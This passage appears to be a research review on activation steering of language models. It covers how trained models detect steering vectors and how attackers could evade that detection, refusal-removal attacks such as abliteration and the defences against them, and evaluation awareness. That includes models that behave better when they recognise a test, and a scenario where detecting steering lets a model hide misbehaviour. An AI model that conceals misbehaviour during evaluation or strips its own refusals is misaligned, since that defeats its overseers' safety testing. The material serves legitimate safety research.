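| Llama 3 70B | 1.7 | 86.9 | 68.5 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6 | 85.5 | 71.4 | 24.2 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 38.9 | 33.0 | 45.6 |
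| Llama 3 8B | 8.1 | 43.3 | 29.1 | 33.0 | 42.6 |

No model gave a false alarm on unsteered prompts in the main test, although Gemma did so 4 to 6% of the time in a separate test of where to add the vector.

Detection in Gemma rose sharply with strength, from zero at 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. A simple statistical model explains this rise by the difficulty of distinguishing a weak vector from the ordinary variation between prompts. If activations normally vary along the vector with a standard deviation of 1, a detector that flags values above 2.33 has a 1% false-alarm rate. Its detection rate is only 9% for a shift of 1, but 95% for a shift of 4.

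Whether the trained models detect steering depends on how the vector was computed. Rivera and Africa computed vectors for the same concepts in other ways and rescaled them to the same length. Gemma detected 91% of those from a logistic classifier, which had a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the training vectors. It detected only 1% of those from the first principal component, which had a similarity of 0.29. An attacker could therefore escape detection by computing the vector differently, if it still steered the model as intended.

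Training also damaged Gemma's other abilities. Its MMLU score fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its GSM8K score from 82.8% to 13.0%. Scaling the adapter down to 90% preserved detection but raised the GSM8K score only to 33.2%. The Qwen models' scores fell less.

### Why noticing a vector didn't stop it

All five models in the wrong-answer test became easier to steer after training, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Part of this increase may come from how Rivera and Africa measured success. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen2.5-32B's answers were incoherent, and an incoherent answer can't count as the chosen wrong one. Suppose steering works in 40% of coherent answers both before and after training. The original model's success rate would then be 18%, while a trained model that gives only coherent answers would score 40%. Comparing success rates among coherent answers alone would show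 how much of the increase remains.

Rivera and Africa tested safety only in Qwen2.5-32B, using 100 harmful requests and a vector that favours compliance:

| Steering strength | Complied before training (%) | Complied after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 23 |
| 4 | 2 | 34 |
| 8 | 4 | 37 |
| 16 | 13 | 49 |
| 32 | 19 | 55 |

One of their two explanations is that detecting the injected vector doesn't affect the answer. In Gemma, the later layers gradually turn different injected vectors towards a shared direction, which makes words such as "Yes" and "detect" more likely. Training didn't reward the model for cancelling the vector, so the vector continued to affect the answer.

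The other explanation is that fine-tuning itself erodes safety training. This must account for the rise from 1% to 23% at a strength of zero, because there was no vector to detect or resist. That rise is about two thirds the size of the gap between the two models at the other strengths. The lack of feedback can explain why detection gave no protection, but not why the trained model did worse than the original. Testing a model fine-tuned only on the ordinary instructions that Rivera and Africa mixed into the training data would show whether learning to detect vectors did any additional harm.

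Some models occasionally recover from steering without such training. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models towards topics unrelated to the question. When asked how to calculate a probability, Llama 3.3 70B began to describe body positions, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. It restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8% of all steered answers. The four smaller models improved on theirs less than 1% of the time. Telling the larger model to stop if it went off topic raised its rate of successful recovery to 14.8%.

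The model seems to notice that it has gone off topic mostly by reading its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave a steered model and an unsteered copy off-topic openings, the unsteered copy corrected itself more often. But on-topic text alone could not explain how good the steered model's writing was after it corrected itself. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

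This kind of recovery probably offers little protection against a vector that suppresses refusal. An answer to a harmful request stays on topic, so nothing in the text would trigger a restart.

### Training a model to keep refusing

Developers can also train a model to resist steering. In latent adversarial training, a search finds a change δ to the activations, up to a fixed length, that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible. The developer then trains the model to refuse with δ in place. Other methods train the model to refuse with its refusal direction removed, so that refusal comes to depend on something else.

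Changing the form of refusals can help too. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trained models on extended refusals, which spread the refusal over more of the answer. "Abliteration" is a common name for projecting the refusal direction out of the weights. The attack lowered ordinary models' refusal rates by 70 to 80 percentage points, but models with the extra training still refused over 90% of the time. The training itself lowered their MMLU scores by 0.5 to 1.3%. The attack also made them somewhat less coherent, which is mainly a problem for the attacker. Labunets found that more varied refusal openings made projection less effective, but doubts that varied refusals alone could be a complete defence.

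Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to prevent the attacker from finding a useful direction in the first place. For harmful and harmless prompts, let p be the projection of the activation onto the mean-difference direction. INSEP's training reduces

d = (average p for harmful − average p for harmless)² / (sum of the two variances)

If the two groups have averages of 6 and 0 and variances of 1, d is 18. If training moves the averages to 1 and 0, d falls to 0.5, and the groups mostly overlap. The training also rewards the model for keeping its original refusals and helpful answers, so refusal has to rely on other parts of the model.

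Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows selected results for Qwen2.5-7B. Harm is a classifier's score from 0 to 1 for compliance with harmful requests. Heretic is a tool that searches automatically for the best way to stop a model refusing requests. A prefilled opening makes the model continue from a sentence such as "I'm happy to help with that". The last column shows the share of answers that address the question.

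| Defence | Harm, simple projection | Harm, Heretic | Harm, prefilled opening | Direct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 98.7 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 99.5 |
| ART (refusal without the direction) | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 96.6 |
| ReFAT (refusal without the direction) | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 98.8 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 83.3 |
| AMRA (disguised refusal activations) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 52.7 |

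AMRA's low harm scores are misleading because the model often failed to give a proper answer to any kind of request. Latent adversarial training had a similar problem in Llama 3.2 1B, where it cut the harm score to 0.003 but made the model refuse 86% of harmless requests. ReFAT barely helped against projection in Qwen and made the prefilled-opening attack much more effective.

With INSEP, Qwen's needless refusals rose only from 5.1% to 6.4%, and its MMLU score stayed the same. But the comparison with other defences favours INSEP, which is the researchers' own method. It was the only defence that trained the model against prefilled openings, and the attackers estimated the refusal direction from prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. The other defences ran at their published default settings, and tuning improved most of them, one of them considerably. Brugere and colleagues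 also didn't test an attacker who searches for a new direction in the defended model, or one who fine-tunes it.

### What detection means for safety tests

Developers have a reason to steer models during safety tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5 doesn't always mention it when it recognises a test, so reading the model's answers isn't enough to rule out such awareness.

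Testers can try to use a vector to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations, and with vectors made by contrasting sentences that called a scenario real with sentences that called it fictional. The model talked less about being tested and sometimes gave more misaligned responses. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a second-hand account, puts the increase in misaligned responses at zero to 8%.

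Anthropic found that steering Claude Opus 4.6 modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, according to its safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic offers two possible explanations. The model may be more willing to assist misuse in normal use than the tests suggest, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case that suspicion would also protect against misuse in normal use. Steering also had little effect on the model's unspoken awareness of being tested, so a model that mentions testing less may still suspect a test.

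The method is easier to check on a model whose behaviour outside tests is known. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code during evaluations but not in normal use. A steering vector made the model behave during an evaluation as it would in normal use.

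Steering can also change a model's behaviour without suppressing its awareness of being tested. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, repeated Anthropic's approach on the open model GLM-5 in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. According to the news site gentic.news, vectors unrelated to evaluation changed the blackmail rate as much as the intended ones did. Random vectors can also weaken refusal, so testers need to compare the results with those from unrelated vectors of the same length before they attribute a change to suppressed awareness.

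A model that can detect a steering vector may realise from it that it is being tested. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* raised this objection to the Sonnet 4.5 tests, but doubted that current models were good enough at introspection for the problem to matter much. Lindsey found that Claude noticed subtracted concept vectors about as well as added ones, so subtracting a vector doesn't avoid the problem.

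How much this distorts a test depends on how often the model detects the vector and whether it then behaves differently. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of cases if it believed the situation was real, but never when it notices steering. With Opus 4.1's detection rate of about 20%, the test would find misbehaviour in 8% of cases, which is still a useful estimate. With the 95.5% rate that Qwen2.5-32B reached after fine-tuning, the test would find only 0.45% and miss nearly all of the misbehaviour. No study has yet shown a model using detection in this way, and the fine-tuned models were worse at resisting the vectors they had learned to report.
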